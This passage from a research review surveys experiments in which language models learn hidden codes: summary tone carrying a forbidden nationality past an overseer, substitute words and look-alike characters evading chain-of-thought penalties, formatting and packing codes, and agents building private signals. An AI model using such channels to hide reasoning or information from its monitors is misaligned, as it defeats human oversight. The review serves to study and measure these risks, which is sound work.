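Farquhar and colleagues were testing myopic training, which cuts the link between the two steps. The summary earns only the overseer's score for that summary, and the score for the decision affects only the decision step. In the two-message illustration, the sender's slope becomes zero no matter how well the receiver reads the code. In another five runs with the same rewards, the myopic model scored about 0.4, without the extra points that the forbidden information would have earned, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

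The method fails if the summary's reward depends on the decision that follows. In a variant of the experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the summary was rewarded based on the result. The summary writer quickly learned to convey nationality through sentiment again. A frozen receiver cannot learn a private convention, so this variant is good evidence that a sender can learn to signal through tone without a receiver that adapts to it.

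### An early public code and a later, less public one

When one model writes and reads the summaries, both sides can change together. Appendix F.1 of *MONA* examines whether they did. Farquhar and colleagues gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. They called the result the learned decision advantage:

learned decision advantage = (trained model's reward − frozen model's reward) ÷ trained model's reward.

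The value is near zero when an outsider does about as well with the summary as the model that wrote it, and high when the outsider misses something.

Under ordinary training, the advantage started low and rose gradually. The researchers conclude that the model first learned to exploit the way an untrained model already makes decisions, which required no coordination between writing and reading. Later it found a better strategy that required coordination and made the summaries less useful to the frozen model. They place the two phases only "early" and "late" in training and give no step counts. In their coding task, which used the same model and training scheme, obvious cheating appeared after about 500 steps, but that figure does not apply to the loan task.

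Anwar and colleagues describe this result as a public code based on sentiment, followed after many more steps by a private one. The public code is well supported, but the private one is less certain, because the myopic model also reached an advantage of about 50% without passing on nationality. Its summaries were neutral, and it had become better than the frozen model at making decisions from them.

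Converting the rewards into accuracies shows how much this matters. The myopic model scores about 0.4, so an advantage of 50% means that the frozen model scores about 0.2. These scores correspond to accuracies of about 70% and 60%, a difference of 10 percentage points with no code involved. By the end of ordinary training, the advantage was similar. If we assume that the model then scored 0.9, the frozen model would score 0.45, and the accuracies would be 95% and 72.5%, a difference of 22.5 points. If better decision-making again accounted for about 10 points, the remaining 12 or so would be attributable to a code that the outsider couldn't read.

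The reported harm to the frozen model supports the same conclusion. Its weights never changed, so if its decisions got worse, the summaries must have become harder for it to use, and something in the text probably did become less public.

The trained reader may have learned a different cutoff rather than a fine-grained code. If almost every summary became critical, and the trained reader learned to accept applicants whose summaries were only mildly critical, the frozen model would reject too many people even though the information still lay entirely in the tone. One could test this by asking the frozen model which of two summaries was more favourable, or by giving it a few labelled examples so that it could adjust its cutoff. Appendix F.1 reports only the comparison of rewards and does not name the feature behind the later strategy. The published summaries from late in training still look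 like the earlier ones, with cautious remarks about small surpluses and missing credit reports.

### A repeat that rewarded tone directly

Anwar and colleagues later ran the loan task with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The honest rule again gives 70% accuracy, and their trained model reached about 90%. They measured how well the trained model and the original Qwen could predict the loan decision with and without the summary.

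They report that the summary raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and that the normalised steganographic gap, which compares this gain with the outsider's, was −1.00. The other quantities follow from these two. Since

1 − (untrained model's gain ÷ 0.11) = −1,

the untrained model's gain must be 0.22, or 22 points. Subtracting each gain from the accuracy with the summary gives the starting points.

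| Reader | Accuracy without the summary (implied) | Accuracy with the summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 77% | 88% | 11 points |
| Untrained model | 66% | 88% | 22 points |

The two readers ended up equally accurate, so the value of −1.00 does not mean that the outsider understood the summaries better. The untrained model gained more only because it started lower. Farquhar and colleagues' measure does not account for starting points and would be zero here, because both readers' 88% accuracy corresponds to a score of 0.76. Neither measure shows any sign of a private code.

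If errors are equally common in both directions, 88% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question corresponds to about 0.47 bits per summary. Honest use of cash flow would convey about 0.12 bits. Tone carried roughly four times as much information about the decision as cash flow could, but less than half of the one bit available.

The results were quite different when the readers had to name the applicant's nationality. The trained model was right 44% of the time and the untrained model 46%, both slightly below chance. Every accepted applicant in this data is Welsh and every rejected applicant is English, so a reader that knew the pattern and got 88% of decisions right could also have got 88% of nationalities right, but neither model did. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a model can be better at encoding information than at decoding it. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that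 the decision step never required the model to name a nationality, and nothing in a cold summary indicates that coldness stands for "English".

### Who discovered the tone?

In Anwar and colleagues' repeat, the Qwen model had to be trained to use style, according to the paper's appendix. It did not learn to do so on its own, which the researchers attribute to its being less capable than Gemini. They therefore first trained it for 1,000 steps with a larger Qwen model judging its summaries. The judge rewarded a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, and it penalised any mention of nationality. It also scored the summaries for quality, based partly on whether they commented favourably or unfavourably on every attribute. The researchers then trained the model for 2,000 steps in the manner of Farquhar and colleagues.

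The judge acted as a fixed decoder, which removes the starting problem described in Section 2. The repeat shows that an untrained model can read such a tone and that the code persists through 2,000 steps of training on decisions, but it is not a second case of a model discovering tone.

If anything, the failed first attempt counts slightly against the idea that tone is easy to find. The task was nearly the same and the receiver could presumably tell a warm summary from a cold one, but the smaller model didn't start using tone. Perhaps its early summaries varied too little in tone, or its updates were too noisy. The paper doesn't establish which, but one model may readily find a channel that another can't.

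The repeat also gives little evidence about the later phase. Anwar and colleagues report that they saw only the public code and that training became unstable if they continued, so we can't tell whether a private code would have emerged with more training.

### Does a revealing tone count as steganography?

Farquhar and colleagues call the behaviour steganography and believe they were the first to show it arising under standard reinforcement learning for language-model agents. Anwar and colleagues would not call it steganography, because their definition requires a positive gap. They regard the trained Qwen's tone as an open signal because it relies on associations that the untrained model shares, as probably all language models do.

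The case for calling it steganography starts with the fact that the overseer, a capable model, read every summary in the original experiment and found almost nothing to penalise, while nationality was driving the decisions. The bank in the example would have a biased lending process and a monitoring report that showed almost no problems. It would hardly matter to the bank that another model could have acted on the same tone.

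But the overseer failed mainly because it was asked to rate hints of nationality, and a worried remark about someone's savings is not one. If it had rated how strongly each summary leaned towards acceptance, it could easily have seen the lean. Those ratings alone would not reveal a violation either, because an applicant with poor finances should get a discouraging summary. Revealing a violation requires comparing applicants who differ only in nationality, which an overseer that sees one summary at a time can't do. The swap test works because it changes the input, so nobody has to decode the text.

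Specifying the payload resolves much of the disagreement. If the payload is the decision, tone is a public code, and the gap between the two readers is zero because both recover the decision. The gap is also zero if the payload is nationality, but because neither reader recovers it.

Whether an outsider picks up a favourable or unfavourable slant also depends on which outsider is tested. Anwar and colleagues tested the strength-or-weakness code described in Section 1 with a comparison reader they had trained on ordinary summaries. That reader reached only 72% accuracy, against 100% for the intended receiver. A reader that has learned to decide from the finances may miss the slant.

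### From one tone to coarse cues in general

The original experiment addresses one of the three senses of "found first", which is earliest in training. It shows that one model, on one task, used a widely readable cue before something less readable. This result alone does not establish a general rule that coarse cues come first.

The task made tone look unusually good. The payload was a single bit meaning "accept" or "reject", which readers already associate with praise and criticism, so the sender did not have to establish an arbitrary code for warmth and coldness.

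A fairer test would keep the summaries but replace the loan decision with a neutral one, such as which of two identical offices should handle the application. Nationality would determine the office, and a warm summary would not suggest one office over the other. If the model still learned to use tone first, tone would have to have some advantage beyond its link with approval, perhaps that a model can easily vary it across a whole message. If the model instead began to use list order or particular words, it would seem that tone came first in the loan experiments because the decision was about approval.

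Five runs are few, but enough to make it unlikely that the use of nationality was a fluke of random sampling. But they all used the same model, instructions and biased data, so they cannot show whether another model would do the same. The smaller Qwen model needed direct rewards for tone, which suggests that some models would not.

Appendix F.1 measures only how public the code was, so a move from public to private codes there doesn't establish a move from coarse to fine ones. If the later strategy was a shifted cutoff for tone, the model adopted a more private code while still using a coarse channel. The order in which a model discovers codes also doesn't show that fine ones are inherently slow to learn. Schulz and colleagues found that a model could master a formatting code within about a hundred reinforcement-learning steps when they supplied the code.

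Finally, a single set of weights both wrote and read the loan summaries. Training can jointly adjust how a code is written and read, which may be harder with separate agents. Farquhar and colleagues have a little evidence on this from an auction game, which they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it could pay. Both could profit by taking turns winning at a very low price, but to do so they had to learn whose limit was higher. In some versions they could also exchange comments.

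During training, the agents tried several ways to share this information. They stated their limits openly, hinted that they would not push hard in a round, or opened with a bid at a fixed fraction of their limit. They also tried a numerical code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a limit above the historical average and 0.01 meant a limit below it. These attempts raised rewards for a while, but none lasted, and the agents went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to long episodes and simultaneous updates to several agents. Nobody had forbidden the agents to share their limits, so the game does not test hidden messaging. But plain statements, vague hints and a precise numerical code all appeared during exploration, and the researchers do not report that the coarser signals came first.

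## How quickly training teaches substitute words, formatting codes and arbitrary choices

Tone alone could carry the message in the loan task because each summary had to convey only one bit. A model that works through a problem in writing has to record a new result at every step, which is more than a single overall tone can convey. Experiments on written reasoning therefore show what happens when a model needs a channel that carries more information. In most of these experiments, the text is read either by the model that wrote it or by a program, so the results show how quickly a model can learn to produce a code, but not how two separate agents would agree on one.

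### Banned words and their substitutes

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on three reasoning tasks. The models wrote out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. Training rewarded correct answers, and a simple program subtracted a penalty for forbidden strings in the reasoning. The researchers did not suggest using a code in any prompt. Schulz and colleagues class this as encoded reasoning because the text didn't have to look innocent.

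In the multiplication task, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers. When the researchers banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned seven strings, including "times", the model switched to a typesetting command for a raised dot. Finally, they banned about 70 alternatives listed by another language model, and the Qwen model used a Unicode character that looks like an asterisk but was not on the list. The three runs took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes to converge. Less familiar substitutes may take longer to find, but one reported run per list is weak evidence. The researchers also introduced the penalties in stages, which could have lengthened the later runs.

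These substitutes are fine-grained, but any reader can understand them. They escaped the penalty only because the program compared strings rather than meanings.

The same model also tracked a coin through a series of flips, as in Section 1's coin task. Here the researchers banned the words "Heads" and "Tails" and, later in training, the letters H and T. In successful runs, the model wrote another pair of letters, such as R for heads and L for tails. Skaf and colleagues note that, unlike "times", these letters have no existing connection to the words they replace.

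That may not be true of every run. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a post about the same experiments, reports that more than one run used S and D. A reader commented that these could stand for "same" and "different", which is how the task describes each flip. The post also describes a model that wrote R for heads, L for tails and apparently S when the coin stayed on the same side. Another run kept H and T but wrote them in look-alike characters.

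To check whether the model relied on its letters, the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves. With a neutral opening, accuracy stayed at 98%. When the opening also fixed the letter for the first flip, accuracy fell to 55% or 56%. A fixed letter is wrong in about half the problems, so accuracy should fall to roughly this level if the model read the letter and continued from it.

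The model rarely found such a code. In the final version of the experiment, only one of three runs converged within six hours, although the researchers had tuned the training to encourage varied outputs. According to the post, the reward could stop rising while the model was writing H and T for each flip, even though changing a single H to almost any other letter would have increased it. In runs that succeeded, the reward often jumped after a plateau, which suggests that the model learned quickly once it had produced a working code by chance.

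Two further tests suggest that the main difficulty is finding the substitution, since a model that has seen it has little trouble using it. When the prompt suggested an everyday word for each side of the coin, the model learned to use the code quickly and consistently. Adding finished coded solutions to the training batches also sped up learning, and the model converged faster as the researchers added more, up to a tenth of the batch.

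### Names the model had never seen

The third task was to work out what characters in a story knew or believed. Skaf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it ten times with different random seeds, and penalised the characters' names whenever they appeared in the reasoning. Every 96 steps, they tested the model on stories that included names held out of training, and read the reasoning by hand.

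The model soon used fewer plain names and more substitutes in both sets of stories, so it had learned general ways of avoiding names, not just a stand-in for each one. Its methods included nicknames, initials, generic nouns and changes of case. The score on the questions dipped when plain names had almost disappeared and recovered as substitutes spread, which suggests that the model needed some way to refer to the characters.

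This is weaker evidence of a working code than the coin task provides. The researchers did not repeat the test with a fixed opening, and some of the examples they count as encodings look more like confusion. In one, the model treats a name in the question as a typo for a different character's name. In others, it labels characters "Raz", which doesn't show who did what because the label applies to everyone.

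In an early version of this task, the model learned a formatting code before a lexical one within a single run. The prompt asked for the final answer in lower case. Midway through training, the model began writing the characters' names in lower case, which got them past the program, and by the end it was using initials. The researchers attributed the lower case to the prompt's wording and removed all such instructions from later versions. The prompt had made lower case common in the model's output, so reinforcement learning had many chances to reward it.

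### Did the penalty decide the channel?

The program in these experiments reacted only to particular strings, so changing the string was the one way to avoid the penalty and keep the reasoning intact. Tone was not a practical alternative, because a warmer or colder account of a coin flip doesn't record which side landed up. The results therefore show which lexical or typographical change a model makes when it has to make one, but not that models prefer lexical codes to coarse semantic cues.

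Familiarity seems to affect which of these changes models learn first. The post suggests that models trained against weak monitors may first find solutions that rely on the original meaning of the language, and only later learn codes with no such connection. Its examples are the synonyms in the multiplication task and a logic puzzle in which the model misspelled a forbidden word. But no run in these experiments moved from a synonym to an arbitrary symbol. The pattern comes from comparing different tasks, and "heads" and "tails" have few everyday synonyms. If the pattern holds, models learn public codes before private ones, and both kinds are fine-grained.

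### How private a substitute word is

Anwar and colleagues used the coin task to study how well outsiders can read substitute words. The researchers chose the words, so their results give no evidence about how models discover substitutes. They trained the four-word model from Section 1's worked example and another that used one substitute word for each side of the coin.

| Text written by | Comparison reader | Words the reader did not know | Normalised gap | Reader's gain |
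|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-word model | Knew no substitutes | 4 | 0.92 | about 4 points |
| Two-word model | Knew no substitutes | 2 | 0.70 | about 15 points |
| Four-word model | Knew one substitute per side | 2 | 0.29 | 37 points |

In each of the last two rows, the reader didn't know two of the words, but the gaps are very different. Anwar and colleagues conclude that privacy depends on more than the overlap between two codebooks, and that one has to measure what a particular reader can do. They don't test why the gaps differ, but a likely reason is that a reader who knows some of the words can use them as clues to the others. If it knows which side was up after one flip, it can work out which side is up after the next from the description of that flip, and so guess what an unfamiliar word means.

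The same would be true of a receiver. Two agents that already share part of a code could add new words one at a time, and the receiver would have a good chance of reading each new word correctly before being trained on it. In the terms of Section 2, the receiver would already lean towards the right reading. By building a private code this way, the agents could avoid much of the difficulty of starting from nothing.

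Such codes are also not very private. When Anwar and colleagues gave untrained Qwen models more time to reason about text from the two-word model, the gap shrank, and they stated the meaning of the substitutes more often.

### A formatting code supplied or invented

Schulz and colleagues measured learning speed more directly. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer short algebra questions and hide five yes-or-no values in the formatting of the words. The prompt explained the code and gave a worked example, and a program read the values back. When the prompt also listed the values, so the model only had to pass them on, accuracy was nearly perfect within about a hundred reinforcement-learning steps of 64 answers each, or about 6,400 answers in total.

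In another run the model designed its own code. It had ten values to hide, and the same model, in a new context, tried to recover them from only the answer and a description of the code. Accuracy reached 99% within 140 steps, or about 9,000 answers. The two runs differ in the number of values and in the decoder, so the extra 40 steps don't show how much longer training takes when the model has to design the code. Still, the runs suggest that a model can design and master a code about as quickly as it masters one it is given, provided that the prompt tells it to design one and the receiver gets the description.

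Schulz and colleagues report only how accurate the model's invented codes were, not what the codes were. A full list would bear directly on which channels models prefer, but it would need careful reading. In their version of this test without training, the prompt asked for a "formatting scheme", which already points the model towards one kind of channel.

One clue comes from an early training run that Schulz and colleagues mention while testing their monitor. In that run, the model settled on putting a header of bold and plain words before the answer, a pattern the monitor usually flagged. The header's words play no part in solving the algebra problem, so the model can format them freely. It seems to have added the header as a convenient place for the code, though this also made the code conspicuous.

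### Bold words against extra spaces

Schulz and colleagues also taught codes by supervised fine-tuning, so the models did not have to discover them. Five models learned to encode given values in two formatting codes. One marked words as plain, bold or italic, and the other varied the number of spaces between words. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly.

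| Model | Plain, bold or italic (3 symbols) | Number of spaces (5 symbols) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 700 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 500 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 300 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 1,900 |

Four of the five models learned to use spaces faster than bold type, and Inkling-Small learned almost four times as fast. A run of spaces may be easier to write because it goes in one place, whereas bold type needs marks on both sides of the word.

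But the two columns differ in more than the formatting. The bold-and-italic code had three symbols and the code of spaces had five, so a random guess would be right a third of the time for the first and a fifth for the second. The values also came from different puzzles. The three-symbol values are running totals that look close to random, while the five-symbol values track a ball under one of five cups, with at most two possible positions after each move. If the messages kept those patterns, the five-symbol ones were more predictable, which could have made them easier to copy. The researchers also trimmed the training text more tightly for the bold-and-italic code.

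The step counts are noisy as well. The researchers tested each model every 100 steps on 40 prompts. Qwen passed 90% accuracy on the bold-and-italic code within 300 steps and 95% within 500, then fluctuated around 97%. When accuracy changes this slowly near the threshold, chance variation in one test can move the crossing point by a few hundred steps. Noise probably doesn't explain the gap for Inkling-Small, but it may explain the 200-step gaps for the other models. A fair comparison of the channels would use the same alphabet and messages for both codes and repeat each run several times.

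*StegoBench*, a benchmark of 18 ways to hide information in text, tests a much wider range of codes under supervised fine-tuning. Training worked when a code depended on local choices of individual tokens, and codes based on word choice gave the strongest results. Two of these reached bit error rates of 0.7% to 3.2% and 0.2% to 1.7%. If errors are independent, a 32-bit payload would arrive intact about 80% of the time at an error rate of 0.7%, but only about 35% of the time at 3.2%. Codes that required control over a text's structure or the statistical distribution of its words were far less reliable, and several collapsed during training. Small and mid-sized models often matched larger ones on the codes that models could learn.

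This result suggests that coarse codes aren't always easier to learn. A word-choice code is fine-grained and private, yet models learn it well from examples because each choice depends on little else in the text. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) found in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that models usually learned a code more easily when it followed their own internal representations of words.

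### Arbitrary choices in a packing task

Passing on known values is easier than computing them in secret. When the 35-billion-parameter Qwen had to keep a running yes-or-no total in the formatting of its algebra answers, its accuracy was only 69% after 760 reinforcement-learning steps. It placed the first value correctly and was close to guessing from the third onwards. A model that got two of the five values right and guessed the rest would score 70%, so Qwen could probably track the total internally for a couple of steps before losing it.

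By contrast, the model's accuracy rose from chance to 100% within about 20 steps in Section 1's packing task, where each of nine values determined whether a trial packing included the first item. The table compares this with the other reinforcement-learning runs.

| What the model had to do | Text that hid the values | Number of values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on given values, supplied code | Algebra answer | 5 | Near 100% within about 100 steps |
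| Pass on given values, own code | Algebra answer | 10 | 99% within 140 steps |
| Compute values, supplied code | Algebra answer | 5 | 69% at step 760 |
| Compute values, own code | Algebra answer | 10 | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |
| Compute values, supplied code | Trial packings | 9 | 100% within about 20 steps |

To check that the successful models were using their hidden records, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in a record and let the model continue. In the two successful packing runs, one of which is the outcome-only run described below, 84% and 71% of the later values carried the error forward. A model computing the total internally would have returned to the correct values.

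Supervised fine-tuning allows a closer comparison, because the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen worked with the same kind of payload, nine values with three possibilities each. With bold and italic type, it needed 500 steps to learn to encode values it was given and 10,200 to learn to compute the values itself and encode them. In the packing task, which hides the values in arbitrary choices, it had learned to do both by its first test at step 100. That is at most a fifth of the steps it needed to copy given values into formatting. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the choice of channel can matter more than the difficulty of the task.

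In the slow run on algebra answers, the model first got all nine values right in the same answer at step 4,300. Its success rate stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then rose past 90% over roughly the next 900 steps. Someone who had stopped the run at step 9,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

### Why arbitrary choices are easy to use

Schulz and colleagues attribute the result to which choices the task leaves open. A trial packing is supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can use the payload to choose whether the first item goes in without doing worse at the task. In an algebra answer, by contrast, each word has to help solve the problem while its formatting carries a value. They expect hidden computation to be feasible wherever a task contains many repetitive choices that don't matter, such as variable names in code.

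In the loan task, the model could mention or leave out a missing credit history for any applicant, and this freedom may also have helped it. If so, part of tone's advantage there came from the model's freedom to choose what the summary included rather than from coarseness.

A related explanation is the amount of work a language model must do in the single pass through its network that produces each token. To pass on a given value, it has to encode the value while continuing the visible answer. To compute in an undisguised code, it has to read the previous value, update it and write the result, but it has no visible answer to continue. Hidden computation in ordinary text requires all of these steps in the same pass. Schulz and colleagues suggest that models lack the mechanisms to combine them, and that supervised training can slowly build those mechanisms.

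They offer this as a hypothesis because they did not design their experiments to test it. The hypothesis agrees with *StegoBench*, where codes that depend on local choices were the most trainable. It also makes free choice and low workload hard to tell apart, because a choice the task leaves open needs no work on the visible answer.

The packing task also has the advantage that every line of an answer has the same layout, with the coded choice at the same point, so the model never has to search for the next place to write. The penalty was milder too, since the highest suspicion rating removed half the reward for hidden values in the packing runs and 90% of it in the algebra runs. The harsher penalty can't explain the long plateau at 69%, because the algebra answers stopped looking suspicious early in training, but it might have steered the model away from a usable code before then.

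An experiment could separate the effect of the regular layout from that of free choice by keeping the repetitive lines but dictating every packing, so that the model had to hide the code in the spacing or typeface. If the model still learned within 20 steps, the regular layout would matter more than free choice.

Both explanations cover only how a model learns to write the values, because a fixed program read them in these runs. A second agent couldn't tell from the first item in a bag alone whether it meant "yes" or "no", so the channel that one model mastered in 20 steps could be among the slowest for two separate agents to discover.

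### Rewarding every value or only the outcome

In the 20-step run, the model earned a reward for each of the nine values it placed correctly. Ordinary training usually rewards only the final result, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the packing task and rewarded only the last value of the running total, which the model wrote openly at the end. The prompt still described the code.

The 35-billion-parameter model did not improve in 40 steps. Its final answers were right 54% of the time on average, and the values hidden in its packings stayed at chance. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 100% accuracy on final answers by step 30. The accuracy of its hidden values also rose to 100% over that period, although training did not reward them, so it had adopted the code to get the answers right.

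A small calculation shows why the outcome alone is such a poor guide. Suppose a model computes each value from the previous one and makes a mistake with probability *e* at every step, independently of the others. In a yes-or-no total, a second mistake cancels the first. Value number *k* is therefore correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)ᵏ / 2.

| Mistakes per step | Average accuracy over nine values | Accuracy of the ninth value |
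|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 55.5% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| 1% | 95.3% | 91.7% |

A model that improves from guessing to one mistake in four gains 5.5 percentage points if every value counts toward the reward, but only 0.1 points if only the last value counts. Detecting a 0.1-point improvement would take a very large number of answers. The outcome reward becomes informative only when the model is already fairly reliable.

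The larger model may already have been above that threshold before training. Schulz and colleagues also tested both models on a longer packing task using only instructions and worked examples, with no training. The larger model's hidden values stayed above chance until around the twelfth packing, while the smaller model's failed much sooner. Nine packings were therefore within the larger model's range before training. On this reading, size helped because the larger model produced partly successful attempts that training could reinforce. Size didn't help in the supervised runs on algebra answers, where the largest model, with 975 billion parameters, still had not learned hidden computation after 2,000 steps, twice as many as it had needed to learn to pass on given values.

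Sparse rewards also affect which channel two agents are likely to find. If the agents succeed only when the receiver recovers the whole payload, a random guess at ten yes-or-no values with no shared code succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so they rarely see a success to learn from. With a single value, half of all guesses succeed, and even a slight preference for the right tone or word immediately raises the average reward. The loan task rewarded only the outcome, but the outcome depended on one bit. An outcome-only reward can therefore make a one-bit cue look easy to learn whether it is coarse or fine, so experiments that compare channels need to keep the payload size the same.

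## What agents learn from feedback when their weights are fixed

Agents with fixed weights face the same sparse rewards. In the main experiment by Dineen and colleagues, each pair of agents receives only a score of 1 or 0 per round. Because the agents reread their records of earlier rounds before every choice, one lucky round can settle what a message means if both agents draw the same conclusion from it.

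### How two records become one code

Suppose the hidden value is 3, the sender picks summary B, and the receiver guesses 1. The round fails, and both agents see a score of 0. The sender's record now contains the value 3, summary B and the score, while the receiver's contains summary B, its guess of 1 and the score. The sender doesn't know what the receiver guessed, and the receiver doesn't know that the value was 3.

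Some rounds later, the value is 3 again. The sender repeats B, and the receiver, which has ruled out 1, happens to guess 3. Because the guess was right, the receiver knows that the value was 3, and the sender knows that the receiver read B as 3.

Failures are harder to learn from because the agents can't tell which of them should change. If the sender reacts to the first failure by moving value 3 to summary C and using B for value 1, the receiver has just ruled out what is now the correct answer. The pair would do better if the sender kept its wording and let the receiver adjust.

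There are 24 one-to-one mappings between four values and four summaries, so identifying the right one takes log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits. A score supplies at most one bit, and a first guess with a 25% chance of success supplies only about 0.8. Even a perfect reasoner facing a sender with a fixed mapping therefore needs at least 4.6 rounds on average. A receiver that tries the values for each summary in random order is equally likely to find the right one on the first, second, third or fourth encounter, so it needs an average of 2.5 encounters per summary, or ten for all four.

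Language models seem to learn much more from successes than from failures. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models with fixed weights sort questions into categories and told them only whether each answer was correct. The models barely learned when the record of past answers included failures, but their accuracy rose steeply when it contained only successes. Given a random sample of past successes with each new question, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy at sorting bank queries into 77 categories. The models were small by current standards. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) later reported that responses improve when the context holds every earlier response with a numerical reward, so poor attempts in the record need not prevent learning.

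The receivers' behavior in Dineen and colleagues' games fits the earlier finding. Dineen and colleagues built a simple decoder that ignored failures and gave each sentence the meaning it had most often carried in past successes. In Section 2's games, where GPT-5.6 Sol read Claude Sonnet 5's messages with about 65% accuracy, the decoder reached about 61%.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents met in random pairs and scored if both named the same letter. After a success in its first round, an agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a failure it switched 97.3% of the time. Critics called it trivial that a model keeps picking a word that worked. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that an early agreement between two agents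 can hinder agreement across a whole population. A single pair, though, can establish a code mostly by repeating what worked. Switching after a failure is risky, because once the sender switches, the receiver's earlier eliminations no longer help it.

### Two yardsticks for a learning receiver

Dineen and colleagues judge how well the models learn by comparing them with two simple strategies for a receiver whose sender never changes its mapping. One is independent trial and error (Section 2), in which the receiver learns each message separately by crossing off wrong guesses.

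Under most-likely guessing, the receiver starts with all 24 possible mappings of messages to values, deletes those that contradict the scores, and guesses the value that the largest number of remaining mappings assign to the message. What it learns about one message can therefore change its guesses about the others. Suppose it guesses that A means 1 and is wrong. Eighteen mappings remain, of which six assign 1 to message B and only four assign B any particular one of the other values. Its best guess for B is now 1, with a one-in-three chance of being right. If the guess about A had been correct, six mappings would remain, and none would assign 1 to B.

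Most-likely guessing has an expected accuracy of 71% after four rounds and 97% after eight, against 50% and 71% for trial and error. Neither strategy uses the meaning of the messages. A model that learns faster than trial and error may only have used the rule that each value has its own message. If it also beats most-likely guessing, it probably expected the right mapping from the start.

### Four summaries of one report

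In the sentence-selection experiment, the public report described a routine inspection that found nothing outstanding. Four prepared summaries put this in different words, for example that the inspection ended without further action. The sender saw one of four private values, was told not to disclose it, and chose a summary from a freshly shuffled list. The receiver saw the report and the chosen summary, but not the list. The prompts instructed both agents to maximise the team's score but did not explain how the score worked, so the agents also had to discover that the hidden value mattered.

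Dineen and colleagues ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairs of models, then tested each pair with its records frozen. Six pairs beat chance, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The summaries are all equally calm, so the sender encoded information by choosing between phrasings with nearly the same meaning.

To test whether feedback caused the improvement, the researchers copied 20 Sol games after round eight, when accuracy was about 54%, and continued each game both with and without further feedback. The pairs finished at 87.5% with feedback and 58% without it, a difference of about 29 points (95% interval 17 to 42). Both agents in the games without feedback still saw their own earlier messages and guesses, so exposure to the sentences alone did little to improve accuracy.

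The figure of 54% is lower than either reference strategy would reach by round eight. The comparison is unequal, because a live sender can change its mapping while the receiver is learning it. But it suggests that Sol pairs are not especially quick at this task and succeed because they keep what works for long enough.

Accuracy depended on both agents' records. In another 20 Sol games, it was about 95% when both agents kept their records, 39% when the sender's was cleared throughout, and 25%, exactly chance, when the receiver's was. Without its record, the receiver guessed 0 in 319 of 320 final tests.

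For value 0, the sender without a record chose the same sentence in 79 of 80 tests, which gave the receiver a pattern to learn. For the other three values, it usually picked the summary whose number on the list matched the value. The receiver never saw those numbers, and the list changed order every round, so these choices gave it no information about the value. Sol therefore first tried to signal through list position rather than tone or wording, which is consistent with the reliance on order that Aharon and colleagues found. If the receiver had seen the same numbered list, position might well have been the first channel these agents used.

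### When both agents see the right answer

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) gave their agents much more information. The sender had to use a short string of meaningless letters to point out one of four objects, drawn from eight that differed in colour, shape and size. After every round, both agents learned which object was the target. The researchers prompted the agents to develop a consistent code and had them play 200 rounds.

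Despite this help, the agents, which all ran on GPT-5.4 mini, did worse than the Sol pairs. When 25 different strings were available, agents that could see only the last 20 rounds averaged about 75% over the final 50 rounds, and those that also kept a private notebook averaged 87%. Chance was 25%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about feedback itself, but these results show that revealing the answer does not guarantee a reliable code.

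With eight strings, just enough to name the eight objects, both kinds of agent averaged only 54%, and the eight notebook runs split into clear successes and clear failures. If the sender uses one string for two objects early on, it can fix the mistake with a spare string when there are 25, but when there are eight, both agents have to notice and agree on the only unused one. Capacity beyond what the payload needs can therefore make a code easier to establish, which gives agents a reason to prefer a fine-grained channel to a coarse one with barely enough values. Spare capacity isn't always necessary, though, since Sol succeeded with Dineen and colleagues' four summaries, which also left none.

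In most runs, the agents learned a table of whole strings rather than a system in which, for example, the first letter gives the colour. They therefore learned nothing about the other strings from feedback on one. Talebirad and colleagues also found that the senders, not the receivers, limited how well the pairs communicated. Most senders used six or fewer distinct strings for the eight objects, and the receivers decoded these almost as well as any fixed table could. Some senders with notebooks reassigned strings mid-run, which undid what the receiver had learned.

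By contrast, Dineen and colleagues found signs that senders became consistent before their receivers caught up early in the games. The type of feedback could plausibly explain this difference. A receiver that sees the target after every round can record the right answer immediately, while one that gets only a single bit of feedback has to wait until it guesses correctly.

### Meanings the agents share beforehand

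A pair can skip much of this work if both agents expect the same mapping. Dineen and colleagues measured these expectations with four families of sentences: weather from clear skies to a thunderstorm, stages of the day, compass directions and the inspection summaries. Sol, as sender or receiver, matched the sentences to the numbers 1 to 4 in fresh conversations without feedback. Here the instructions openly asked for coordination. The researchers then paired a Sol receiver with a sender whose fixed mapping was either the favoured one or one that contradicted it.

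| Sentences | Agreement when asked separately | Receiver's first accuracy, favoured mapping | Receiver's first accuracy, conflicting mapping | Early lead over most-likely guessing, favoured mapping |
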